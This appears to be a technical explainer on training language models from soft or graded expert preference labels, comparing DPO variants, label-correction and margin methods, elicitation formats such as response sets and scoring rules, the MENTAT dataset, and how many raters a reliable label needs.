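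Training on a label of 0.7 can teach the chatbot to send the direct reply far more than 70% of the time. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in the ideal case, training on a label $p$ multiplies the reference policy's odds of the direct reply over the gentler one by $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a label of 0.7 multiplies the odds by $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. If the two replies were equally likely before training, the chatbot would almost never send the gentler one afterwards. The odds would be 7 to 3 only if $\beta$ were 1.

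### Soft labels in DPO

Researchers have tried several ways to use soft labels in DPO. Three are easy to compare because each depends only on $p$ and $d$.

Conservative DPO uses the full cross-entropy, so its gradient is $\sigma(d) - p$ and training stops when $d$ reaches the log-odds of the label $p$. It began as a correction for labelling mistakes. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes it as using an estimated error rate to turn hard labels into soft ones. If 10% of the labels are probably wrong, every 1 becomes 0.9, which is label smoothing. The same formula also works with a soft label measured separately for each comparison.

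Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logarithm with a squared error. Its hard version sets the same finite target gap, $1/(2\beta)$, for every pair of responses, so even a unanimous vote doesn't widen the gap without limit. The soft version multiplies that target by $2p-1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5 for a unanimous label, 2 for a label of 0.7, and 0 for an even split.

Furuta and colleagues introduced geometric averaging in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*. They replace the probability of the winning response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, $\pi(y_1)^{p}\,\pi(y_2)^{1-p}$, and swap the weights for the losing response. Dividing the first average by the second gives the ratio of the two original probabilities raised to the power $2p-1$, so the method amounts to multiplying $d$ by $2p-1$ before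 calculating the ordinary DPO loss.

| Method | Loss for one comparison | Gradient with respect to $d$ | Gap where training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, hard label | $-\ln\sigma(d)$ | $\sigma(d)-1$ | None |
| Conservative DPO | $-p\ln\sigma(d)-(1-p)\ln\sigma(-d)$ | $\sigma(d)-p$ | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
| Soft IPO | $\left(d-\frac{2p-1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | $2d-\frac{2p-1}{\beta}$ | $\frac{2p-1}{2\beta}$ |
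| Geometric DPO | $-\ln\sigma\bigl((2p-1)d\bigr)$ | $-(2p-1)\bigl[1-\sigma\bigl((2p-1)d\bigr)\bigr]$ | None, if $p > 0.5$ |

At the start of training, when the gap $d$ is 0, conservative and geometric DPO have the same gradient. For a label of 0.7, it is −0.2, compared with −0.5 for DPO with a hard label. At $d = 2$, conservative DPO has a gradient of +0.18 and narrows the gap, while geometric DPO has a gradient of −0.12 and keeps widening it, about as fast as DPO with a hard label. Geometric averaging uses the soft label to weight the comparison, not as a probability to match.

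The methods also differ when the panel is evenly divided ($p = 0.5$). Conservative DPO pulls $d$ back to zero, which restores the odds that the two replies had under the reference policy. Geometric DPO has a gradient of zero whatever $d$ is, so the comparison has no effect. Its loss in this case is $-\ln\sigma(0) = \ln 2$, or about 0.69, although the paper's abstract describes the loss as approaching zero.

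Developers often drop pairs in which neither response is clearly better. Chen and colleagues quote the makers of Llama 3, who discarded comparisons between similar responses. Chen and colleagues' experiments on translation and summarisation support that practice for ordinary DPO. When they added near-ties to the training data and labelled the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner, performance fell and the policy stayed closer to the reference model. Performance did not fall when they added the same pairs using two extensions of Bradley–Terry that give ties their own probability. An automatic metric or a model picked out these near-ties, so they probably resemble cases where experts are indifferent more than cases where experts firmly disagree.

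### Correcting labels that look wrong

A single error rate treats every comparison alike, so some researchers estimate each label's reliability separately. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, one half removes its influence, and 0 reverses it. The weight falls when the model being trained strongly favours the response that the annotator rejected. In tests with 10% to 30% of the labels deliberately flipped, the trained model's win rate did not fall as that share grew.

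Reversing labels that seem mistaken is useful against careless clicks but risky with experts. Luo and colleagues prove that even if you know the true gap $d$, and a flipped label is as likely beforehand as an unflipped one, the best rule for deciding whether someone flipped a label errs with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. For a gap of 0.85, that is 30%. If one clinician prefers the gentler reply, you can't tell from her vote alone whether she made a mistake or belongs to the 30% who prefer it. Reversing her label could turn a sincere minority view into another vote for the majority.

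### Geometric averaging in practice

Furuta and colleagues first compared the losses on a toy problem with 100 actions, where the reward changes linearly across them. Their 500,000 training examples clustered around the 20th and 70th actions, so one cluster lay in a region of low reward. They generated preferences with a Bradley–Terry model, trained a reward function with each loss, and calculated the policy that follows from each.

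Conservative DPO learned the preferences accurately, but the most likely action under its policy was in the low-reward cluster. Ordinary and geometric DPO moved probability to high-reward actions. The difference arises because the final policy multiplies how common an action was in the data by the exponential of its learned reward. If a bad action was very common, accurate rewards may be too small to outweigh that, but exaggerated ones can be large enough. A smaller $\beta$ would also strengthen the reward's influence, so the example doesn't show that accurate preferences are harmful in themselves.

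They then trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, on summaries of Reddit posts, on conversations that test helpfulness and harmlessness, and on Plasma Plan, a dataset of step-by-step plans for everyday tasks such as seeing a film. In a variant called Skewed, they removed the plan comparisons with labels of 0.8 or more. The table shows how often each trained model's response beat one from the larger PaLM 2-L:

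| Dataset | DPO, hard labels | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Geometric averaging performed best on every dataset, usually beating hard labels by two or three points. Conservative DPO did worse than hard labels on four of the five datasets, and by the most where moderate labels were most common. Soft IPO beat hard IPO on harmlessness (81.9% to 80.4%) but lost narrowly on helpfulness (90.2% to 91.1%). Conservative DPO beat hard labels when the researchers trained one model on both the helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the two sets of preferences can conflict. Its win rates were 72.7% on helpfulness and 72.4% on harmlessness, compared with 71.6% and 70.3%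 for hard labels. Geometric DPO again did better than both.

These simulated labels came from PaLM 2-L, not from experts. Each label was the probability that the model gave to the answer "(1)" rather than "(2)", averaged over both orders of presentation. The model's choices matched human ones on 81% of 861 pairs of plans, but that doesn't show whether a label of 0.7 corresponds to a 7 to 3 split among people. On the original pairs of responses in the Reddit and helpfulness datasets, the labels were mostly near 0.5 or near 1, so the researchers built new pairs to get more labels in between.

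PaLM 2-L also judged the final responses, which favours whichever method best learns that model's preferences. The researchers ran each setting once, and they report trying several values of $\beta$ for ordinary and geometric DPO but not for conservative DPO. The three methods ranked in the same order with two Gemma models, which makes the ranking more credible. All of these models are now several generations old.

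### What a judge needs and what a policy needs

A second test in the same experiments nearly reversed the ranking. Furuta and colleagues used each trained model as a judge by calculating which of two plans its probabilities favoured. On pairs like those in the training data, all three methods predicted PaLM 2-L's choices well. On pairs that included plans from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the accuracy of ordinary DPO fell from 94% to 62% and 66%. Conservative DPO was the most accurate on average, although the model trained with it had written the worst plans.

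The clinicians' comparison shows why the best loss can differ. A developer who asks a judge about the two replies wants to hear 70%, because 95% would hide the three clinicians who disagreed. The chatbot has a different task, since it must send one reply. If it always sends the direct reply, a randomly chosen clinician will agree with its choice 70% of the time. If it copies the clinicians' proportions and sends the direct reply in seven conversations out of ten, the figure is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$, or only 58%. Exaggerating the majority's preference can therefore help a policy and ruin a judge. (This counts votes and ignores how strongly each clinician feels.)

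Plain cross-entropy is the natural choice for training a judge because it is lowest when the judge predicts the correct probability. Geometric averaging is a poor choice because its gradient is zero on comparisons that divide experts evenly, which are the ones a judge of ambiguous behaviour most needs to learn from. If a judge gives 95% to one of two replies that divide clinicians evenly, training on that comparison does nothing to correct the error.

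Accuracy alone would not show whether a judge has learned what proportion of people prefer each response, so that needs a separate test. Wills and colleagues show that a predictor gets the highest possible accuracy as long as every $d$ has the right sign, so when most people prefer the first response, predictions of 51% and 99% score equally well. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that the calibration of reward models correlates strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy on a benchmark.

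Good preference prediction does not guarantee a good policy. The DPO loss depends only on the odds between two responses, relative to the reference policy. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses can become less likely while those odds move in the right direction, which shifts probability to responses that nobody compared. Furuta and colleagues observed that DPO lowered the probability of both winning and losing responses, though they argue that this can help in open-ended tasks.

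The goals of training a judge and training a policy conflict in DPO because one model is both. With a separate reward model, a developer can train the judge to match the experts' proportions, then use $\beta$ to set how strongly the policy acts on the judge's scores.

### Margins for stronger preferences

Another family of methods uses the strength of a preference instead of the share of people who hold it. A margin method requires a wider gap when an annotator marks a response as much better than when they mark it as slightly better. The simplest version subtracts a margin $m$ from the gap $d$, which gives a loss of $-\ln\sigma(d-m)$ and a gradient of $\sigma(d-m)-1$.

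Suppose the gap $d$ is 2, a slight preference has a margin of 1, and a strong one has a margin of 3. The gradients are −0.27 and −0.73, compared with −0.12 without a margin, so even a slight preference makes training widen the gap faster than an ordinary hard label would. If a developer instead recorded the slight preference as a soft label of 0.6, training would reduce the gap to 0.41.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) combines margins with a number $q$ for each prompt, which should be larger where people's choices are noisier. One version of its loss divides only the gap $d$ by $q$ before subtracting the margin $m$, giving $d/q - m$. The other subtracts the margin first and divides the result, giving $(d-m)/q$. With a margin of 3 and a $q$ of 2, the first version requires a gap of 6, while the second still requires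 a gap of 3 but penalises small shortfalls less sharply.

Most prompts have only one comparison, which isn't enough to estimate $q$ directly. Khorasani and colleagues therefore trained five pilot policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measured the gaps on the prompts each pilot had not seen. They then trained a small network to predict $q$ from the prompt, keeping its predictions between 0.5 and 2. They caution that $q$ may reflect the pilots' errors as well as human uncertainty, so it isn't a measurement of disagreement.

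They tested the method on HelpSteer3, whose human annotators rated how much better one response was. A reward model compared responses from each trained version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with responses from the DPO version, on 800 prompts:

| Method | Wins against DPO |
|---|---|
| MMPO, which turns strength into soft targets | 45.8% |
| ODPO, a margin method | 52.8% |
| Fixed margins | 54.8% |
| Margins and $q$, dividing only the gap | 53.3% |
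| Margins and $q$, dividing everything | 55.8% |
| Margins and length normalization, without $q$ | 56.6% |
| SimPO, which uses length normalization | 58.9% |
| Margins, length normalization and $q$ | 65.3% |

Length normalization divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens, so that length alone doesn't produce large gaps. Margins alone helped only a little, and the best result came from using all three components. On AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark with a different AI judge, the full method won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo's answers, compared with 17.8% without $q$ and 16.4% for DPO. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the full method also needs extra computation for the pilots.

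MMPO's result is the most relevant here because MMPO, like conservative DPO, trains on soft targets with cross-entropy, and it too produced a worse policy than hard labels did. This result, which used human ratings of preference strength, fits the pattern in Furuta and colleagues' experiments. Neither comparison measured how well the trained models predicted how people divide, which a judge has to do. Margins would suit that task badly because a margin, like a hard label, sets no gap at which training stops.

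## How can graded judgements be collected from experts?

What an expert's number means depends on the question she answered. Take one of the ten clinicians who compared the two replies to the distressed user. She would send the direct reply, but only just. She finds both replies acceptable, and she expects about six in ten of her colleagues to share her choice. Six formats would turn this one opinion into quite different data:

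| Format | Her answer | What a panel's answers measure | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | The direct reply | The share who choose each reply | Ties, strength and doubt |
| Strength scale | "Slightly better" | How far apart the replies seem | An agreed meaning for "slightly" |
| Slider for each reply, 0 to 100 | 80 and 72 | How good each reply seems on its own | A common standard between raters |
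| Set of acceptable replies | Both | The share who would accept each reply | Which acceptable reply is better |
| Stated probability | 75% sure she would keep her choice if she knew more | How sure each expert is | How much better the reply is |
| Forecast of colleagues | 6 in 10 | What experts believe about each other | The expert's own view |

A forced choice is quick, but a panel of ten can produce only eleven different labels.

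A strength scale collects more information than a vote, but someone has to convert its words into numbers. Suppose seven clinicians find the direct reply slightly better and three find the gentler one much better. Counting votes gives a label of 0.7 for the direct reply. If the developer scores "slightly better" as 0.6 and "much better" as 0.9, the average is 0.45, which favours the gentler reply. With scores of 0.65 and 0.8, the average is 0.515, which favours the direct reply. It is therefore sensible to store the clinicians' original answers so that anyone can redo the conversion later.

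### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice can also mislead when an expert thinks more than one answer is right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking instead for a response set, or every answer the rater considers reasonable.

Suppose ten clinicians judge whether a reply is harmful. Five think only "yes" is defensible, two think only "no" is, and three think both are, because the answer depends on whether the user has a plan. A forced choice records eight votes for "yes" if those three lean towards caution, but five if they give the reply the benefit of the doubt. If each clinician instead gives a response set, which lists every answer they find defensible, eight sets contain "yes" and five contain "no" in both cases.

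Guerdan and colleagues prove that you can't work out the response sets from the forced choices unless the task is "fully specified", meaning the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem right. The simplest fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. In a pairwise comparison, a clearly defined tie option serves the same purpose.

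This affects which judge a developer picks, because a language model may resolve ambiguous cases differently from the experts it is supposed to match. The researchers tested commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. Choosing a judge by its agreement with people's forced choices sometimes gave one that performed 31% worse than the judge chosen using response sets. In a version of the experiment with eight judges, the judge that ranked first on the toxicity task by response sets ranked seventh by forced choices.

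However, the human response sets in these experiments were not real. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. When they assumed this was rare, the best measure based on forced choices did nearly as well as response sets. Response sets did noticeably better once the assumed rate reached about 20% to 30%. Some of the language models had rates that high, but the experiments don't establish whether people do.

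A developer who already has forced choices does not need to collect response sets for every item. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to estimate how raters turn response sets into single choices, and the resulting measure worked almost as well as one based on complete response sets. This would help when experts' time is expensive, although Guerdan and colleagues warn that response sets may take more effort per item.

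### Stated probabilities and scoring rules

A single expert can supply a fractional label by stating a probability, which is how Collins, Bhatt and Weller collected soft labels from individual annotators in 2022. The probability must refer to a defined event, so "How likely is it that the direct reply is better?" is hard to answer without a standard for "better". The clinician could more easily say how likely she would be to keep her choice after learning whether the user had a plan.

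Researchers can encourage honest answers with a scoring rule, which sets a penalty based on the stated probability and what happened. A rule is proper if people get the lowest expected penalty by stating what they believe.

Not every reasonable-looking rule is proper. Suppose the clinician believes that an event has a 70% chance of happening. If the penalty is the plain distance between her answer and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't), then answering 70% has an expected penalty of $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. Answering 100% has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so the rule rewards her for exaggerating. Squaring the distance fixes this:

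| Her answer | Expected distance | Expected squared distance | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |

The squared distance is called the Brier score. If she believes $q$ and states $p$, her expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, which is zero only when $p = q$. The logarithmic penalty, which is also proper, is the cross-entropy loss from the previous section.

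A proper scoring rule gives experts an incentive to report their true beliefs, but the incentive is small. Under the Brier score, a clinician who believes 70% and says 80% adds only 0.01 to her expected penalty. The rule also doesn't make her well calibrated. If events she believes are 90% likely happen 70% of the time, she will score badly, but she has no reason to change her reports until she learns that she is overconfident.

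The larger difficulty is that scoring rules need an outcome. A diagnosis may eventually be confirmed or refuted, but no later event settles which of two replies was better. The developer could score each clinician's answer against the vote of a randomly chosen colleague. The clinician's best answer is then the share of colleagues she expects to choose the direct reply, the kind of forecast that Padmakumar et al. collected.

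Forecasts are useful because each expert draws on her knowledge of many colleagues, but they should never replace her own vote. If the developer paid clinicians for voting with the majority, those who expected to be outvoted would have a reason to hide the minority view that the label is supposed to record.

### MENTAT

MENTAT is a dataset of psychiatric decisions whose soft labels come from specialists' slider ratings. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues describe how nine US clinicians wrote, checked and annotated its 203 questions, each with five possible answers. Questions about diagnosis, treatment and monitoring have one correct answer, while the 28 about triage and 29 about documentation are deliberately ambiguous. In one triage question, a psychiatrist at the gym sees a new patient of his, who smiles, waves and goes back to his workout. The question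 is how the psychiatrist should respond.

Eight clinicians rated the answers to these 57 questions. They saw one question at a time and used sliders to score the validity of each of its five answers from 0 to 100. Each answer was scored independently, so two answers could both get 90. The web page randomized the order of the answers, the starting position of every slider and, where possible, the patient's gender. The clinicians had to touch every slider before moving on. If all the sliders had started at 50, people who barely moved them would have given every answer a middling score. Random starting positions don't remove the bias towards where a slider starts, but they stop it from favouring the same answer every time.

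This produced 657 annotations, each with five scores from one clinician. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from slightly below zero on some questions to 0.8 on others. The researchers kept the questions with low agreement because discarding them might have removed the ambiguity they wanted to capture.

#### From scores to comparisons

To produce labels, Lamparth and colleagues first turned the scores into pairwise comparisons. Whenever a clinician scored one answer above another, that counted as a preference, and equal scores produced no comparison. This removes differences in strictness. Here are two invented clinicians:

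| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D | Answer E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient clinician | 95 | 85 | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| Strict clinician | 60 | 45 | 30 | 10 | 5 |

If experts give five answers different scores but rank them in the same order, they produce the same ten pairwise comparisons. With averaged scores, an answer could look worse just because more of its raters were strict.

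The conversion also discards information about which answers each expert would accept. The lenient clinician might accept A, B or C, while the strict one might accept only A, and a developer deciding whether a chatbot may give answer C would want to know that. Lamparth and colleagues themselves regard differences in strictness as mostly legitimate differences between experts. The conversion also discards the size of the gaps between scores. The lenient clinician's 95 against 85 counts as much as her 95 against 20, and the strict clinician's 10 against 5 counts as a full preference even if he thought D and E equally hopeless.

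#### A slope and an offset for each clinician

The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with two extra numbers for each clinician $a$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[\gamma_a + \alpha_a(\beta_i - \beta_j)]}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the score of answer $i$, which is the same for all clinicians. The slope $\alpha_a$ controls how closely clinician $a$ follows these shared scores. For two answers with a gap of 0.85, a clinician with a slope of 2 prefers the better one 85% of the time, and a clinician with a slope of 0.5 does so 60% of the time. These were the highest and lowest slopes the researchers allowed.

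Since every slope is positive, the model cannot describe a clinician who firmly holds the opposite view. It can only treat her as someone who follows the shared ranking loosely, or move the shared scores closer together. So although MENTAT is meant to preserve disagreement, its labels don't distinguish a panel whose members disagree with each other from one whose members are unsure.

The offset $\gamma_a$ is harder to justify because it makes the prediction depend on the order of the pair. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the chance that A beats B and the chance that B beats A add up to 1. Suppose a clinician has an offset of 0.5 and a slope of 1, and A leads by 0.85. If you enter the pair as A against B, the model gives A a 79% chance of winning. If you enter it as B against A, the model gives B a 41% chance, which leaves A with 59%.

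That would make sense if the order meant something, for example if the first answer in each pair was always the one higher on the screen. All eight clinicians had positive offsets, which Lamparth and colleagues take to mean that they all tend to pick out one answer over the rest. But the code may always list the winner of a comparison first, in which case a positive offset would improve the fit to every comparison, whoever made it. It would also pull the labels toward 50%. For a pair that splits 7 to 3, an offset of 1 would shrink the fitted gap from 0.85 to 0.58, lowering the label from 70% to 64%.

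The main evidence that the extra numbers help is that the answer chosen by the question's writer always ranked in the top three when they were used, but not always when they were left out. The researchers admit this isn't an ideal test. On a question with no single right answer, the writer's choice is one more opinion, and some of the writers were also annotators.

#### Five shares instead of two

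MENTAT's final label is a set of five numbers that add up to 1. To get each answer's share, the researchers drop the slopes and offsets, raise $e$ to the power of each score, and divide by the total. Suppose the five scores are 1.2, 0.6, 0, −0.6 and −1.2:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share among five answers | 47% | 26% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| Share if an expert rules out D and E | 54% | 30% | 16% | 0 | 0 |

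To compare A with B, you divide A's 47% share by the sum of both shares, which gives 65%. The 47% label doesn't mean that fewer than half of the clinicians prefer A to B, and a developer who used 0.47 as a pairwise label would train the judge to prefer B.

The second row shows the researchers' final, manual step. Most of the questions have one or two answers that are plainly wrong, such as an incorrect billing code. One expert identified these answers, and the researchers set their shares to zero and rescaled the rest. The comparison between A and B stays the same, but any remaining answer is now certain to be preferred to D, so a single expert can turn the panel's soft preference into a hard one.

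#### Repeated ratings

Eight clinicians and 57 questions allow only 456 clinician-question pairs, so at least 201 of the 657 annotations must come from clinicians who had already rated the same question, possibly with a different patient gender. Each question has an average of 11.5 annotations from at most eight people, and anyone who rated a question twice is counted twice.

Lamparth and colleagues analyse the annotations by clinician, by question and by patient gender, but in describing the annotation process they don't compare anyone's first rating with a later one. The raw data are public, so the comparison should be possible, and it would help show how much of the disagreement comes from clinicians changing their minds.

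### Does the format change who disagrees?

If some replies are simply ambiguous, people should disagree about them in any rating format. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 annotators recruited through a graduate computer science course. The students rated individual chatbot responses from 1 to 5. At another time, they compared the same responses in pairs, chose the better one or neither, and, if they chose one, said whether it was a little or much better. Two students judged each of the 720 pairs.

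Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for preferences with strength. This is evidence against the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. But the items the students disagreed on were mostly different in each format. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two students' answers were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. When the same student judged the same pair in both formats, the preferences matched only 60% of the time.

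Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. That may be too strong, because nobody judged the same items twice in the same format, so some of the mismatch between formats could come from students who would have changed their answers anyway. With only two students per item, a single careless answer could also make an item look ambiguous. Still, it would be risky to assume that a panel that divides over a reply in one format would also divide over it in another.

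Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with experts and found a large difference between formats. For *JudgmentBench*, 51 practising lawyers assessed AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. For some tasks they scored each answer against a rubric, a list of specific criteria that earn or lose points. For others they picked the better of two answers. The researchers had told a language model to write answers at three levels of quality, so they knew which answers were supposed to be better.

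| | Pairwise preferences | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality answer won | 67% | 54% |
| Correlation with the intended ranking | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row is a better guide to a single judgement than the correlation, which combines all the lawyers' judgements on a task, about 17 for each pair of quality levels, and then ranks only three levels. A modest advantage in each judgement can therefore produce an almost perfect ranking.

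Much of the advantage may come from length, because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues made new versions of the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that part would reduce the 67% to roughly 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%, although length may have affected the rubric scores too. They also point out that thorough legal work may need to be longer, so preferring longer answers isn't necessarily bias.

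The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the qualities the researchers varied, such as nuance and willingness to take a position. On about three quarters of the criteria, answers of different quality got the same number of points. Ambiguous behaviour is a further reason for caution, because *JudgmentBench* scores a format by how well it recovers a known order, and there may be no such order when competent experts disagree. Unlike preferences, rubrics also record which points the expert thought mattered.

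### Signs of indecision

Researchers can also find out whether people were unsure by watching how they read. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred 1,000 prompts and pairs of responses so that people could read only the text under the mouse pointer. Three people from a pool of 300 Prolific crowdworkers judged each pair.

Readers went back and forth between the two responses in about 18% of trials. This was more common among people who disagreed with each other, which suggests that some disagreement comes from hesitation. Simply rereading text was more common among people who agreed. People who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Reading behaviour might help identify uncertain items in a large dataset, but it is weak evidence about any one vote.

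Many readers didn't finish the responses. They skipped more words towards the end, especially in the response they went on to reject. In the clinicians' example, the gentler reply mentions the crisis line only in its last sentence, so a rater who stopped early might reject it because they thought the crisis line was missing. Clinicians may read more carefully than crowdworkers who were paid $3 for ten comparisons, but it would be unwise to assume so.

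### A protocol for one ambiguous reply

Better procedures can remove some of this noise without removing real disagreement, as Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. A developer might apply the evidence above to a chatbot that partly gives in to a user's mistaken belief.

A man writes that he started an antidepressant four days ago and feels no different. He has concluded that he is immune to it and plans to stop. Reply A says that some people don't respond to a particular drug, so he could be right, but that these drugs usually take several weeks to work and he should talk to his prescriber first. Reply B says that four days is too soon to tell, explains why, and asks him not to stop without talking to his prescriber. Some clinicians will think A encourages the mistake, while others will think B may make him feel contradicted, so that he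 stops reading before he gets to the advice.

#### What the experts see

Each clinician sees the man's full message and both full replies. The replies are about the same length, so that length can't determine the choice. The page shows them in random order, doesn't name the models that wrote them, and records which was on the left. If the analysis includes an offset, it then measures how strongly a clinician tends to choose the reply on the left.

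A short note tells every clinician that the chatbot is a general-purpose assistant, that it has no information about the man except what he wrote, and that this type of drug normally takes several weeks to work. Without the note, two clinicians might disagree because one imagined a chatbot run by the man's own clinic. The note doesn't say how much weight to give accuracy or tact, because the developer wants to measure how clinicians disagree about that.

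#### What the experts answer

The clinicians answer five questions, in this order:

1. For each reply, would it be acceptable to send? The options are "yes", "no" and "it depends on something I don't know", with a box to say what.
2. Which reply would be better to send? The options are A, B and "no difference", which the instructions define as being equally content to send either.
3. If one is better, is it slightly or much better?
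4. Out of ten other clinicians in your field, how many would choose A, how many B, and how many "no difference"?
5. What is the main reason for your choice?

Clinicians judge acceptability first because choosing a winner may make the other reply look worse. The fourth question comes after the clinician's own vote so that thinking about colleagues doesn't influence that vote. The developer can score these forecasts by their squared distance from the actual vote shares, leaving out the clinician's own vote, but shouldn't reward the vote itself.

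Suppose ten clinicians answer as follows:

| Question | Answers | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable to send | A: 6 yes; B: 9 yes | Four clinicians have doubts about A or reject it |
| Better reply | A: 3; B: 5; no difference: 2 | The label for A is 0.4 if each tie counts as half a vote |
| Strength | Slightly: 6; much: 2, both for B | Nobody strongly prefers A |
| Average forecast | A: 2; B: 7; no difference: 1 | The clinicians expect more agreement on B than there is |

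A forced choice would have hidden the two ties and produced a label for A of 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, depending on how those two clinicians happened to vote. The other answers show that the objections to A are more serious than the objections to B, so the replies aren't nearly interchangeable despite the label of 0.4. The developer should keep each clinician's answers under an anonymous code and ask all the clinicians to judge some items again a few weeks later.

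#### Why they answer before any discussion

Suppose instead that the ten clinicians talk first, and a senior psychiatrist argues firmly for B. Two of the three who preferred A switch to B, and the label for A falls from 0.4 to 0.2. They may have switched because he pointed out a danger they had missed or because they didn't want to contradict him, but the label is the same in both cases. The ten votes are also no longer independent, so they are weaker evidence of how other clinicians would divide.

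Discussion can still be useful. MENTAT's clinicians debated conflicts over the wording and answers of the questions, but each rated the ambiguous answers alone. In the antidepressant example, the clinicians could meet after submitting their answers, compare reasons and vote again. The developer would store the second vote separately. If a clinician changes her vote because she had missed a sentence, her first vote was partly a reading error. But her disagreement belongs in the label if she understands the other side's reasons and still prefers A.

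## How many experts does one label need?

The ten clinicians stand in for a much larger group, such as everyone qualified to judge the reply, and another ten would probably produce a different label. If the votes are independent, the typical size of this sampling error is

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share in the whole group and $n$ is the number of experts asked. The table shows what happens when 70% of the whole group prefers the first reply:

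| Experts asked | Typical error in the label | Chance that the first reply doesn't get a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.05 | Under 0.01% |

Halving the error in a label takes four times as many experts. About twenty are enough to tell a 70–30 split from an even one, because the difference of 0.2 is then twice the typical error. Telling 70–30 from 60–40 with the same confidence takes more than eighty.

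Two experts tell you very little about how divided their profession is. If it is divided 70–30, they disagree $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$ of the time. If it is evenly divided, they disagree 50% of the time, so a disagreement between two experts barely helps distinguish the two cases. Yet HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, has a median of two physician graders per item.

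The formula uses the number of different experts, so a clinician who answers twice still counts as one. Her second answer helps to measure occasion noise, which is how much her own judgement varies. MENTAT's repeated ratings therefore provide less information about the profession than they would if each came from a different clinician.

Votes also add less information when the voters tend to make the same mistakes, which is a problem for anyone hoping to replace experts with AI judges. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, collected votes from 32 language models on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 crowdworkers answered each question, mostly about whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the models' votes estimated the share of crowdworkers who chose each answer only as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen human votes would, depending on the task. Adding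 any number of similar models would raise that figure to 4.0 at most.

### Shrinkage

If three clinicians out of three choose the direct reply, the raw label is 1. That is probably too high, since a 70–30 profession produces three matching votes for the majority view about a third of the time. Shrinkage corrects for this by adding some imaginary votes, called a prior, before calculating the share. With a mild prior worth two votes each way, the label becomes

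$$\frac{3+2}{3+4} = \frac{5}{7} \approx 0.71$$

The prior matters less as real votes accumulate. A hundred votes out of a hundred would give 102/104, or 0.98. Label smoothing would change a unanimous label by the same amount no matter how many experts voted.

The size of the prior is a guess about how often experts divide. If clinicians really are unanimous on most comparisons, pulling every small panel's label towards 0.5 will make most labels worse. The prior could instead be centred on the average share for similar comparisons, or on a judge's prediction.

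### Noisy labels can train a judge but can't grade it item by item

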